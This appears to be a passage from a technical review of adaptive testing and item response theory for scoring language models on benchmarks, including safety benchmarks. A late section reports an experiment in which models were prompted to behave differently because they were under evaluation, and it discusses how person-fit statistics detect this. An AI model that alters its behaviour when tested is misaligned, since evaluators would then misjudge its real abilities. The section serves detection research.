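The weight that best controls the adaptive estimates compresses the random ones too much, so no single weight suits both schedules. Inflated spread also makes an assessment look more reliable than it is, because the usual reliability measure compares the spread of the estimates with their error. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, note earlier findings that certain adaptive algorithms can cause reliability to be overestimated in this way.

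Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap correction, which measures the bias by simulating new assessments from the estimated strengths. In their simulations, the correction removed most of the bias. They could not apply it to the essays because simulating a new assessment requires the scheduling algorithm, and its details were unavailable.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 language models under six pairing schedules, including random and Swiss pairing, with 50 trials per configuration. They compared raw win rates and average scores with a statistical model that adjusts for opponents' strength and judges' biases. In almost all settings, the statistical model recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons. Its advantage was largest under the Swiss system and two other uneven schedules, where rankings based on simple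 averages stopped improving and remained much less accurate than the adjusted ranking, even with the most data. Win rates ignore opponents' strength, so any Bradley–Terry analysis would probably achieve part of this gain. The simulation also measured only rank order, which can be correct even when the estimates exaggerate the differences between models.

Katoch and colleagues found that scheduling also mattered in MT-Bench, a set of conversations judged by GPT-4. They estimated that the judge favoured the second answer enough to give it about 54% of wins between equal models. The model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b had the opposite pattern. A random order would spread this advantage evenly on average. When the order is uneven, the analysis must include each answer's position, or part of the judge's preference will appear as a difference between models.

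### What the log needs to contain

A list of items and scores is enough to compute an ability estimate. Checking whether the selection was ignorable also requires a log of the information available to the selection rule at each step.

| Information to keep | Check it allows |
|---|---|
| Every input to each choice, including outside data and any transcript that a judge read | Whether the choice used anything that the analysis leaves out |
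| Version of the selection code, its settings, random seeds and the items available | Whether the recorded answers reproduce the route |
| Every attempt, marked as answered, refused, timed out or crashed, with retries | Whether missing results differ between models or item types |
| Raw outputs, original scores and any later changes to them | Whether selection and analysis used the same results |
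| The earlier turns visible to the model at each question | Whether answers in the same conversation depend on one another |
| The reason for stopping | Whether someone ended the test because of unrecorded information |

A replay is the most direct check on an automatic selection rule. The evaluator runs the selection code with only the recorded answers, original settings and random seeds, then compares the resulting item sequence with the real one. If they match at every step, the selection used no hidden information about the model. If they differ, the first mismatch shows where to look for the cause, which might be a timeout that someone later rescored. The replay needs the original scores because a corrected answer key would change the sequence even if the selection had been sound.

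A judge's choices are harder to replay. One option is to check whether features of the transcript, such as the length or quality of the reasoning, predict the next question among records with the same items and scores. If they do, the scores alone do not explain the selection. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence, because the judge may have used a feature that nobody measured.

Evaluators can rerun a language model when answers are missing or questions share a context, which gives them an advantage over those who test people. Suppose a log of 200 tasks contains 100 passes, 60 failures and 40 timeouts, and the evaluator wants to know how the model performs without a time limit. Rerunning the 40 tasks with more time gives 4 passes and 36 failures. The original log therefore contained 100 of the 104 passes (96%) but only 60 of the 96 failures (62.5%), and ignoring the timeouts would have raised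 the ability estimate by about 0.43 on items with discrimination 1. For shared contexts, the evaluator can repeat a sample of follow-up questions in fresh contexts and compare the pass rates. Reruns require the exact model version, prompts, tools and sampling settings, so the log should include them.

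## Tests on stored answers of language models

In a replay, researchers run an adaptive test on a table of answers that each language model in the study has already given to every item in the bank. When the selection rule picks an item, the software looks up the stored answer instead of asking the model. Because the researchers know how each model did on the whole bank, they can check how closely the short test reproduces that result.

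The likelihood argument for ignoring adaptive selection assumes that answers follow the item response model exactly. Real answers follow it only roughly, because some items have wrong answer keys, some items overlap, and some language models have unusual strengths. Replaying adaptive selection on stored answers tests whether the ability estimates are still accurate under these conditions.

The main experiments in four papers are replays of stored answers: Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann and colleagues), ATLAS (Li and colleagues), and two papers on safety benchmarks, one by Spagliardi and colleagues and one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) also uses replays, and extends adaptive testing from pass-or-fail items to outputs scored between 0 and 1, such as summaries and translations. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026)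 ran the adaptive test live in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, giving 38 models both a full bank of medical questions and a separate adaptive test.

The studies judge the short test against different references, which affects what their results can show.

| Study | Calibrated on | Tested on | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 models | 467 checkpoints of six models | Rank by accuracy on a second benchmark |
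| Li and colleagues | 3,467 to 4,680 models | 386 to 521 models | Full-bank ability and full-bank accuracy |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 19 to 72 models | 10 models per split | Rank by full-benchmark safety score |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Three-quarters of up to 192 models | The remaining quarter | Full-benchmark score and rank |
| Zheng and colleagues | Over 40,000 medical students | 38 models | Full-bank ability |
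| Balkır and colleagues | 17 models | 4 models per split | Rank by full-dataset score |

### Ability scoring and item selection

Unlike an ordinary short test, Fluid Benchmarking selects items adaptively and scores models by ability instead of accuracy. Hofmann and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. They used six benchmarks and six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each model. Every checkpoint answered every item, producing more than 13 million answers.

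Their main measure pairs benchmarks that test similar skills: ARC Challenge with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. They ranked each checkpoint by its short-test result on one benchmark and by its accuracy on the other, then averaged the distance between the two ranks. A smaller distance means that the short test better predicts performance on the other benchmark.

| Items | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
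|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 items, scoring by ability reduced the distance by 5.9 ranks, and adaptive selection reduced it by another 4.0. With 500 items, the reductions were only 0.7 and 0.1. Scoring by accuracy gave a larger distance with 100 random items than with 50, so differences of a rank or two may be due to chance.

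The reference in this experiment is accuracy on a different benchmark, so ability scores gain no advantage from sharing item parameters with it. Accuracy on the full benchmark had a distance of 9.1, so 50 adaptive items scored by ability predicted results on the second benchmark slightly better than accuracy on every item of the first. However, the experiment does not show whether an adaptive estimate is correct for its own benchmark. The 467 checkpoints also come from only six training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints probably make similar errors.

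Adaptive selection had a larger effect on noise. To measure noise, Hofmann and colleagues added up the sizes of the changes in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next and divided the total by the net change over training, so a score that rose steadily would get a value of about 1. With 100 items, the average was 19.8 for random items scored by accuracy, 17.8 for random items scored by ability and 6.1 for adaptive items. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting items adaptively rather than from scoring by ability.

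The absolute values are harder to interpret. The value was 23.8 for full-benchmark accuracy and 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random items, although using more items should reduce noise. This is probably because some models barely improve on some benchmarks, so the net change is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large.

Spagliardi and colleagues tested the same three combinations on six safety benchmarks. They held out 10 models at a time, ranked them with the short test, and measured how well that ranking correlated with the ranking from the full benchmark. The table mostly uses the shortest test length they tried at which the adaptive method reached a correlation of 0.90. The adaptive method did not reach 0.90 at any length they tried on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions.

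| Benchmark | Items used | Random items, safety score | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

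Here ability scoring alone made almost no difference, except on WMDP, where it made results worse. This may be because the reference is the share of safe responses on the same benchmark, which the safety score on a random sample estimates directly. Ability scoring can help more when the reference is performance on a different benchmark. Li and colleagues found such a benefit without adaptive selection. Rankings on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, correlated at 0.50 with rankings on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions when both used accuracy, and at 0.74 when both used ability.

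Adaptive selection raised the correlation substantially on three of the six benchmarks, slightly on WMDP and not at all on HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues expected the largest gains where discrimination varies most between items, because the rule can then pick out a few very informative ones. This is only a rough guide, since discrimination varies least on SimpleSafetyTests, where the gain was large.

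The adaptive test failed most clearly on SafetyBench. With 19 items, its correlation was about 0.71, against 0.46 for random items. But random items reached 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. Scoring by ability cannot explain this by itself, because random items scored by ability reached 0.97. Errors in the item parameters are a more likely cause. Each split left only 19 models to calibrate 11,435 items, so many items probably looked highly discriminating by luck, and the selection rule favors such items.

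### Agreement with full-bank ability

ATLAS gives the most direct check on the ability estimate. Li and colleagues calibrated each bank on 90% of the available models and replayed the adaptive test on the other 10%. They averaged the absolute difference between each model's adaptive estimate and its full-bank ability, and did the same for accuracy, reconstructed with the p-IRT formula. The table compares ATLAS in its strictest setting with 100 random items. An accuracy error of 0.020 is two percentage points.

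| Benchmark | Adaptive items (average) | Ability error, adaptive | Ability error, 100 random | Accuracy error, adaptive | Accuracy error, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

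On every benchmark, the adaptive test estimated ability at least as well as 100 random items did, and it used fewer items. Its ability estimates were computed without accounting for the adaptive selection but stayed close to estimates from the full bank, so the selection did not require a large correction.

The errors are still larger than expected from the stopping rule. In this setting, ATLAS has a target standard error of 0.1, which corresponds to an average absolute error of about 0.08. The errors on TruthfulQA and ARC are close to 0.08, but those on the other three benchmarks are almost twice as large.

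Part of the excess arises because the reference uses Warm's estimate and the adaptive test uses the posterior mean. When Li and colleagues used the posterior mean for both, the error on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087. The error fell only to 0.136 on WinoGrande and 0.138 on GSM8K. The remaining excess may come from poor model fit, or from language models for which the bank has too few informative items.

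A replay can also make an adaptive test look more accurate than it is when the item bank is small. Li and colleagues ran ATLAS separately on MMLU's subjects, some of which have fewer than 100 items. On computer security, the strictest setting gave every model all 84 items in the bank. The ability error was 0.019, but the adaptive test and the reference used the same answers, so this figure doesn't measure how well adaptive selection works.

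The medical study by Zheng and colleagues used a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national examination for medical undergraduates. The adaptive test stopped when the standard error reached 0.3, after an average of 37 items, and cut the average testing time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. Its ability estimates had a reported correlation of 0.988 with those from the full bank, and both sets of estimates ranked the 38 models in the same order.

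That agreement is closer than the test's precision should allow. Two of the models had full-bank abilities of 0.98 and 0.97. With standard errors of 0.3, an adaptive test would put them in the right order barely more than half the time, and the list contains many pairs nearly as close. The root-mean-square error was 0.15, about half of what the standard error implies. These results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

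A simulation in the same study gives a more believable measure of the benefit of adaptive selection. Zheng and colleagues used the parameters of the real bank to generate answers for 3,600 artificial test-takers with known abilities. After 50 items, the root-mean-square error was 0.40 with adaptive selection and 0.51 with random selection. Reaching a standard error of 0.316 took an average of 58 items with adaptive selection and 89 with random selection. However, the simulated answers followed the item response model exactly, so the experiment leaves out the deviations from the model that make replays of real answers useful.

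### Recovering benchmark scores and rankings

Adaptive selection was less successful at recovering accuracy. In the ATLAS replays, 100 random items gave a smaller accuracy error than the adaptive tests on three of the five benchmarks. The random tests were longer, which can explain the result on TruthfulQA, where the adaptive test used only 48 items, but not the result on GSM8K, where 70 adaptive items gave an error of 0.039. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, 70 random items would give an error of about 0.031.

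One reason is that the selection rule selects items that are informative about ability. Bank accuracy weights every item equally, including the many low-discrimination items that the rule tends not to select. An adaptive test can therefore estimate ability well but provide little information about part of the bank.

Longer adaptive tests did not help much either. On WinoGrande, the accuracy error was 0.050 after an average of 32 items and 0.048 after 70. If the error had come mainly from having too few answers, it would have fallen by about a third. Most of the error probably came from the formula's predictions for the other items. Removing the guessing parameter from the formula reduced the error to 0.036 with 51 items.

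The plain pass rate on 100 random items from a bank the size of WinoGrande's has an average absolute error of at most about 0.04, whatever the model's true accuracy. Li and colleagues got larger errors with the item response formula, 0.048 from 70 adaptive items and 0.049 from 100 random ones. An evaluator who wants only the model's accuracy on the bank, and can run 100 items, may do better to use the pass rate on a random sample than the formula.

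Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead predicted full-benchmark scores with a regression on a model's estimated ability and its score on the short test. They fitted the regression on the calibration models, applied it to the held-out models, and repeated this over 20 random splits. They did the same for the random tests, so any difference in error came from the choice of items.

On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively selected items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the third, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. With 25 items, adaptive selection gave 4% to 21% less error. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks in the study.

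The advantage lasted longer for a combined score covering all eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that estimates from 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than estimates from 25 random ones, and that it took about 55 random items to match them. Beyond 100 items, the two methods differed little. Adaptive selection therefore seems most useful when each answer is expensive and the evaluator can afford only a few dozen.

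Tasks with continuous scores need a different formula for the answers. Balkır and colleagues treat a score as a draw from a normal distribution. Its mean, μ, follows the same kind of curve as the chance of passing an item, and its variance is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The variance is largest when μ is 0.5 and shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1, as it does for pass-or-fail items. With this formula, the selection rule can work as before.

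Their test ranks several models together. It gives more items to neighbouring models whose order is still uncertain and prefers to test the cheaper model of such a pair. Whether one model gets another item therefore depends partly on other models' scores. The log contains all of those scores, so inference can still ignore the selection if it uses a joint likelihood for all the models.

Balkır and colleagues collected scores for 21 models on every item of five tasks, which included summarisation, translation and question answering. In each of five rounds, they calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked the other four. With 2% of the full evaluation budget, the adaptive method's rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the full-dataset rankings. Random sampling with the same budget scored 0.13 lower. If there are no ties, the adaptive method put about 88% of model pairs in the same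 order as the full dataset, and random sampling about 81%.

The method stops testing a pair once it reaches a nominal 95% confidence in their order. Checking repeatedly and stopping the first time this level is reached could produce too many false conclusions, even though the likelihood is correct. In the replays, 99% of the orderings reached this way were right, so this did not seem to be a problem. The savings exclude calibration, which requires full results from many models. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings offset calibration after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

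### The raw pass rate on adaptive items

The Fluid Benchmarking ablation covers three of the four combinations of two item-selection methods and two scoring methods. It leaves out adaptive selection with accuracy scoring. Based on the worked examples, that combination should compress or even reverse differences between models.

The other pass-or-fail replays leave the same gap. Li and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues score their adaptive tests by ability or by an accuracy reconstructed from it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the short-test score as an input to their regression but do not report how well that score does alone. Any of these teams could fill the gap from their stored answers, without running the models again. For now, the case against the raw pass rate rests mainly on mathematics and worked examples.

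Zheng and colleagues are the exception, since they list each model's pass rate on its adaptive items. Across the 38 models, this pass rate correlated at 0.912 with accuracy on the full bank. Such a high correlation may be surprising, since pass rates on adaptive items are supposed to be misleading.

The medical bank, however, is close to a best case for the pass rate. Its difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.20, so the selection rule cannot give strong models much harder items than weak ones. Even the hardest item, at 1.44, is well below the strongest models' abilities, which exceed 2. OpenAI's o1, the top model, passed 90.7% of the full bank and 90.4% of its 73 adaptive items. A bank with a wider range of difficulties would have brought o1's pass rate on the adaptive items closer to 50%.

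Even in this bank, the pass rate put some models in the wrong order. The small qwen2.5-3b passed 62.5% of its adaptive items, and the much larger qwen2.5-72b passed 56.3%. On the full bank they passed 46.1% and 72.8%. Both item difficulty and, probably, chance contributed to the reversal. The two models took only 24 and 32 adaptive items, so each pass rate has a standard error of nine or ten points.

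The reported ability estimates, −0.24 and 0.84, restore the expected order of the two models. But some of the estimates are hard to reconcile with the pass rates. A third model, qwen2.5-7b, passed 43.5% of 23 items, yet its estimated ability of −0.10 is higher than that of qwen2.5-3b. Items in this bank differ so little in difficulty that easier questions are unlikely to explain why qwen2.5-3b's pass rate was 19 points higher. The reversal in pass rates is therefore stronger evidence against the raw score than the restored order is for the ability estimates.

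### What stored answers leave out

Replays have advantages over live experiments. Every method works from the same answers, so any difference in results must come from how the methods select or score items. Researchers can also repeat the test over many random splits of the models with very little extra computation.

Full-bank ability is an imperfect reference because it usually depends on the same item parameters as the adaptive estimate. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of items with calibrated difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, all with discrimination 1, but the hardest items actually have a difficulty of 1.5. A model of ability 2 takes a long adaptive test of those hardest items and gets an estimate of about 2.5. The full bank gives a closer estimate, about 2.35, because two-thirds of its items have correct parameters. The replay would show an error of 0.15, although the real error is 0.5.

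Full-bank accuracy does not depend on the item parameters, so comparing an adaptive estimate with it can reveal errors that a comparison with full-bank ability would miss. In this example, the adaptive estimate predicts an accuracy of 84.5%, and the model's actual accuracy is 82.8%. Agreement with another kind of test is also useful evidence. Zheng and colleagues compared their adaptive estimates for 34 models with the models' scores on 141 open-ended medical questions, and found a correlation of 0.83 with the scores from each of two AI judges. This supports the broad ordering of the models, but a correlation of this size cannot confirm small differences between them.

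Average absolute errors and rank correlations also show little about the direction of errors. If adaptive selection raised every model's estimate by the same amount, the ranking would not change. A plot of average signed error against full-bank ability would be a better check, because it would show whether the test consistently favours strong or weak models.

Most replays also use only one answer per model and item, but a live model may answer the same item differently the next time. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their tests, the median model's results changed on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and on 25% of items in TruthfulQA. Much of the difference between the two sets probably comes from the scoring, since the TruthfulQA scorer is sensitive to small changes near its threshold.

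This variation matters little when a short test draws from a large bank, because the usual standard error already accounts for chance in each answer. It matters more when the test uses most of the bank. If a model takes all 84 items of a bank twice and 25% of its results change at random, its pass rate typically shifts by five or six points. A replay shows no shift because it uses the same answers both times.

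A model can also change after its answers are stored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the results of one model, accessed through a commercial interface, changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months. Ordinary repetition would explain only about 2%. The results of a live adaptive test of that model would have differed from the stored reference even with perfect item selection and scoring.

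The stored tables are also cleaner than live evaluation logs. Li and colleagues kept only models with complete answers, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed responses that the judge could not score. Their results therefore provide little evidence about timeouts, crashes or failed scoring during an adaptive test. Most of the test models also came from the same pool as the calibration models, although ATLAS includes separate checks on new families and later releases.

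A replay also cannot show what happens when earlier questions remain in the model's context, because the stored answer to an item is the same whatever came before it. A replay therefore satisfies this part of local independence automatically. The live test by Zheng and colleagues does not show the effect either, because they also presented the items independently. An evaluator who plans to ask adaptive questions within one conversation would need a live trial that compares shared and fresh contexts.

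## How errors in the item model undo the result

A likelihood that leaves out the selection rule can still be wrong, because it multiplies the probabilities of the observed answers, which are computed from estimated item parameters. Errors in those parameters affect fixed tests too, but they can do more harm in an adaptive test, because the selection rule uses the same parameters to choose the items.

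### Items that look better than they are

The information rule favours items with high estimated discrimination. An estimate can be high because the item sharply separates strong test-takers from weak ones, or because a few lucky or unlucky answers during calibration raised it. The rule selects items in both cases, so the items in an adaptive test tend to have overestimated discriminations, even if the estimates are right on average across the bank. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance.

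Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe a bank of 100 copies of one item with a true discrimination of 1.4. The copies differ only in their small, random calibration errors (a standard deviation of 0.05 for the discrimination). Picking the ten copies that look most informative at ability 0 overstates the information in the test by 20%, so the reported standard error is about 9% too small.

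*Capitalization on Item Calibration Error in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Glas, 2000) is an early study of this problem. In its simulations, items calibrated on small samples appeared in tests more often, especially those calibrated on only 250 people. Changing the selection criterion or the ability estimator did not remove the effect. For a 20-item test, errors in the ability estimates were larger with a bank of 1,200 items than with a smaller bank, presumably because a large bank offers more overestimated items to choose from.

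Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect of calibration errors using simulated banks of 197 and 788 items, modelled on a real test of English grammar. For abilities between −1 and 2, adaptive tests overstated their information by 12% to 24% when the items were calibrated on 1,000 people. With 500 people, the overstatement was about 30%, and close to 40% at ability 1. The reported standard errors were therefore 5% to 10% too small with 1,000 people and about 12% too small with 500. At some abilities, more than 90% of the items that the selection rule chose from the larger bank had overestimated discriminations, compared with about half of the items in a test of randomly chosen items.

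Calibration errors affected the ability estimates much less. For abilities between −0.5 and 1.5, Olea and colleagues found no difference in actual error between the two calibration samples, and the adaptive test remained more accurate than a random test of the same length. In the main simulation by Veldkamp and Verschoor, calibration errors raised the root-mean-square error of ability by 6% to 17%. The estimates can be worse at the ends of the scale. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) cites earlier work in which the bias there reached 0.3 standard deviations or more.

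Overstated precision matters most when it determines the length of the test. If a test overstates its information by 30% and stops at a reported standard error of 0.3, the real standard error is about 0.34. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Item Calibration Error on Variable-Length Cognitive Diagnostic Computerized Adaptive Testing*, cite earlier evidence that small calibration samples make such tests end too soon. They simulated tests that diagnose which of five skills a person has mastered, and found the same pattern under only two of the three answer models they tried. Calibration errors made almost no difference under the third, in which each skill adds separately to the chance of passing.

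These simulations use large calibration samples compared with those available for language models. Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models, and Spagliardi and colleagues had as few as 19. With so few models, it can happen by chance that every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails. The fit then keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit unless a prior constrains it.

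Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two random halves, calibrated the items on each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first. When calibrated on the second half, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Priors on the item parameters raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Even then, because information depends on the square of discrimination, the peak information of such items would be only about half the value estimated from the first calibration. Calibrating on all the models should reduce the problem, but few studies of language models have many more models to add.

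### One ability for several skills

The likelihood also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability on every item. If this is wrong, an adaptive test may measure different skills in different models because it gives them different items, and this does more than add noise to their scores.

Suppose that in the 20-item test with two blocks, the first block and the easy block test factual recall, while the hard block tests multi-step reasoning. Two models have a recall ability of −1, but one has a reasoning ability of 1 and the other −1. Each takes the easy block in 97% of runs, and in those runs they have the same expected score, although the stronger reasoner would have passed 27% of the hard items and the weaker one 5%. A third model, with a recall ability of 1, usually takes the hard block, so half of its answers concern reasoning. Comparing its score with those of the first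 two models mixes a difference in recall with the result of a reasoning test that the other two rarely take.

The selection is still ignorable here, because a likelihood with separate abilities for recall and reasoning would need no term for the routing. But an evaluator who uses one ability has the wrong formula for the probability of each answer, and the resulting error depends on the route.

A model's performance on safety benchmarks needs more than one number to describe it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 language models separately on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for common factors behind them. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The exact number of factors is uncertain, since one version of a standard check supported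 only two.

Refusal strictness shows how a combined score can mislead. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes needless refusals. A model that simply refuses more often therefore scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

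Within a single benchmark, one ability seems to work better. Li and colleagues checked this for ATLAS by calculating how far each answer differed from the formula's prediction, then correlating these differences between pairs of items. If ability accounts for everything the items share, the correlations should be near zero. Their average was at most 0.011, although positive and negative values can cancel in an average. The share of pairs above a common warning level of 0.20 is more useful, and it ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K to 2.1% on TruthfulQA.

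They also calculated RMSEA, a measure of how far a fitted model departs from the data. By convention, values below 0.05 indicate good fit, values up to 0.08 acceptable fit, and values above 0.10 poor fit. The comparison included tinyBenchmarks and metabench, a 2025 project by Kipnis and colleagues that also shortens benchmarks to a fixed set of items.

| Benchmark | ATLAS | metabench | tinyBenchmarks |
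|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.057 | 0.052 | 364 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.069 | 0.139 | 371 |
| HellaSwag | 0.048 | 0.050 | 647 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 | 507 |
| ARC | 0.060 | 0.081 | 370 |

ATLAS fits acceptably on all five benchmarks. It fits clearly better than metabench on TruthfulQA and ARC, and about equally well on the other three. The RMSEA values for tinyBenchmarks are so far outside the normal range that the calculation probably failed, so they do not show how much worse its fit is. Li and colleagues blame its calibration, which estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 language models.

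### Models stronger than the calibration set

Calibration can determine an item's difficulty only if some models pass it and others fail. If every model fails, the fit to the answers keeps improving as the assumed difficulty rises, so the estimate grows without limit. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but then the prior sets its value. This is why Hofmann and colleagues got a group of items at effectively the same maximum difficulty.

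Those items may differ widely in difficulty. Suppose two items have discrimination 2 and true difficulties of 4 and 6, and the abilities of 100 calibration models follow a standard normal distribution. The chance that all 100 models fail is 79% for the first item and more than 99% for the second, so the calibration data will probably be the same for both. Yet a new model of ability 5 would pass about 88% of items like the first and 12% of items like the second. If the bank lists both kinds at difficulty 5, the new model's ability estimate approaches 6 on a long test of the easier kind and 4 on a long test of the harder kind. A comparison between two frontier models could then depend mainly on which of these items each one got.

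Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped the items that every model failed. This avoids false difficulty estimates, but it also removes the items hard enough to test stronger models. If the hardest remaining item has difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, it provides only 18% as much information about a model of ability 4 as an item of difficulty 4 with the same discrimination would. The test would need more than five times as many of the easier items to reach the same precision.

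Li and colleagues used ARC to test how well a calibration transfers to new models. In one test, they calibrated on models outside the Mixtral family, which has a distinctive architecture, and then tested the 321 Mixtral models. In the other, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The table gives the average absolute errors under the strictest stopping rule.

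| Models tested | Error in ability | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Held-out family | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Later releases | 0.126 | 0.044 |

The difference in ability error between the random selection and the held-out family is small enough to be due to chance. For later models, the error rose by half, which is unlikely to be chance. The true increase could be larger, because the reference abilities, estimated from the full bank, also used the old item parameters. If later models had seen some ARC questions in training, for example, those items would have become easier for them, and both ability estimates would be off for the same reason.

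The error in reconstructed accuracy does not have this problem, and it rose by more than a third in both tests. But all these models came from the same public leaderboard, so the results provide little evidence about a model far stronger than any on it.

### A check on the standard errors

The published ATLAS figures allow a further check on how well the item model describes the answers. These calculations are not from Li and colleagues. If the errors were normal, ATLAS's target standard error of 0.1 would imply an average absolute error of 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08, far below the 0.157 on HellaSwag. The adaptive test and the full-bank reference share some answers, which should make the expected error slightly smaller than 0.08.

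The spread of the errors gives a clue to the cause. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation of their absolute sizes is about three-quarters of the average absolute size. The actual spread can be calculated from the published uncertainty of each average and the number of language models.

| Benchmark | Average error | Spread if errors were normal | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
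| TruthfulQA | 0.064 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ARC | 0.084 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| GSM8K | 0.150 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| WinoGrande | 0.155 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| HellaSwag | 0.157 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The TruthfulQA results match the theory's prediction. On the other four benchmarks, the spread is too wide for normally distributed errors with the same variance for every model, so a minority of models probably have very large errors while most have reasonably small ones.

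The replays showed that much of the excess on HellaSwag comes from using different estimators for the adaptive and full-bank values. At this precision, the choice of estimator should hardly matter for a typical model, but it can matter a lot for a very weak one that passes items at little more than the guessing rate. Such a model's answers are almost as likely under a low ability as under an extremely low one, so the prior can pull the posterior mean well away from Warm's estimate even when the bank is large.

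The choice of estimator explains little of the excess on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Some models on these benchmarks may have reached the 500-item limit before their standard error fell to 0.1. Capitalization on chance is probably a minor cause, since ATLAS calibrated on thousands of models. Even the 12% to 24% overstatement that Olea and colleagues found with 1,000 people would raise the expected error only from 0.08 to about 0.09. The remaining possible cause is error in the item model itself. For example, the most informative items may test a different mixture of skills than the whole bank does. The published averages are not enough to separate these causes, but plotting each model's error against its ability and test length would help.

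### When a model behaves differently under test

The likelihood is computed from the answers an AI model gave, so if the model behaved unusually because it was being tested, even a perfect item model will estimate the ability it displayed rather than its normal ability. A person-fit statistic can sometimes detect this. It measures how improbable the pattern of answers is under the item model at the estimated ability. Failing easy items while passing hard ones, for example, produces a poor value.

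Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench items by telling language models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to all items or only to some, such as one category of harm. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest harm category | 90% |
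| Items containing a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

A model that is cautious on every item mostly looks like an ordinary model with a higher safety ability. Detecting this caution requires an earlier ability estimate for comparison. When one was available, a 40-item test flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. The experiment used prompts to make the model cautious, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

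Person-fit statistics would also work less well on answers from an adaptive test. If a model has an even chance of passing every item, no pattern of passes and failures is more surprising than any other, so the statistic cannot detect misfit. Real adaptive tests include some easier and harder items, but far fewer than a full benchmark. An evaluator who wants this check could also give every model the same small set of easy and hard items.

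### Remedies and their evidence

The most thorough remedy for calibration error is to account for uncertainty in the item parameters throughout the test. In the Bayesian version that Fink and colleagues studied, calibration produces many plausible sets of parameters for each item instead of one best set. After each answer, the software averages over these sets when it updates the ability estimate and when it calculates how informative each remaining item would be. In their simulations, this reduced bias and mean squared error more than two methods built on a correction to Warm's estimate. The benefit was greatest when calibration errors were large.

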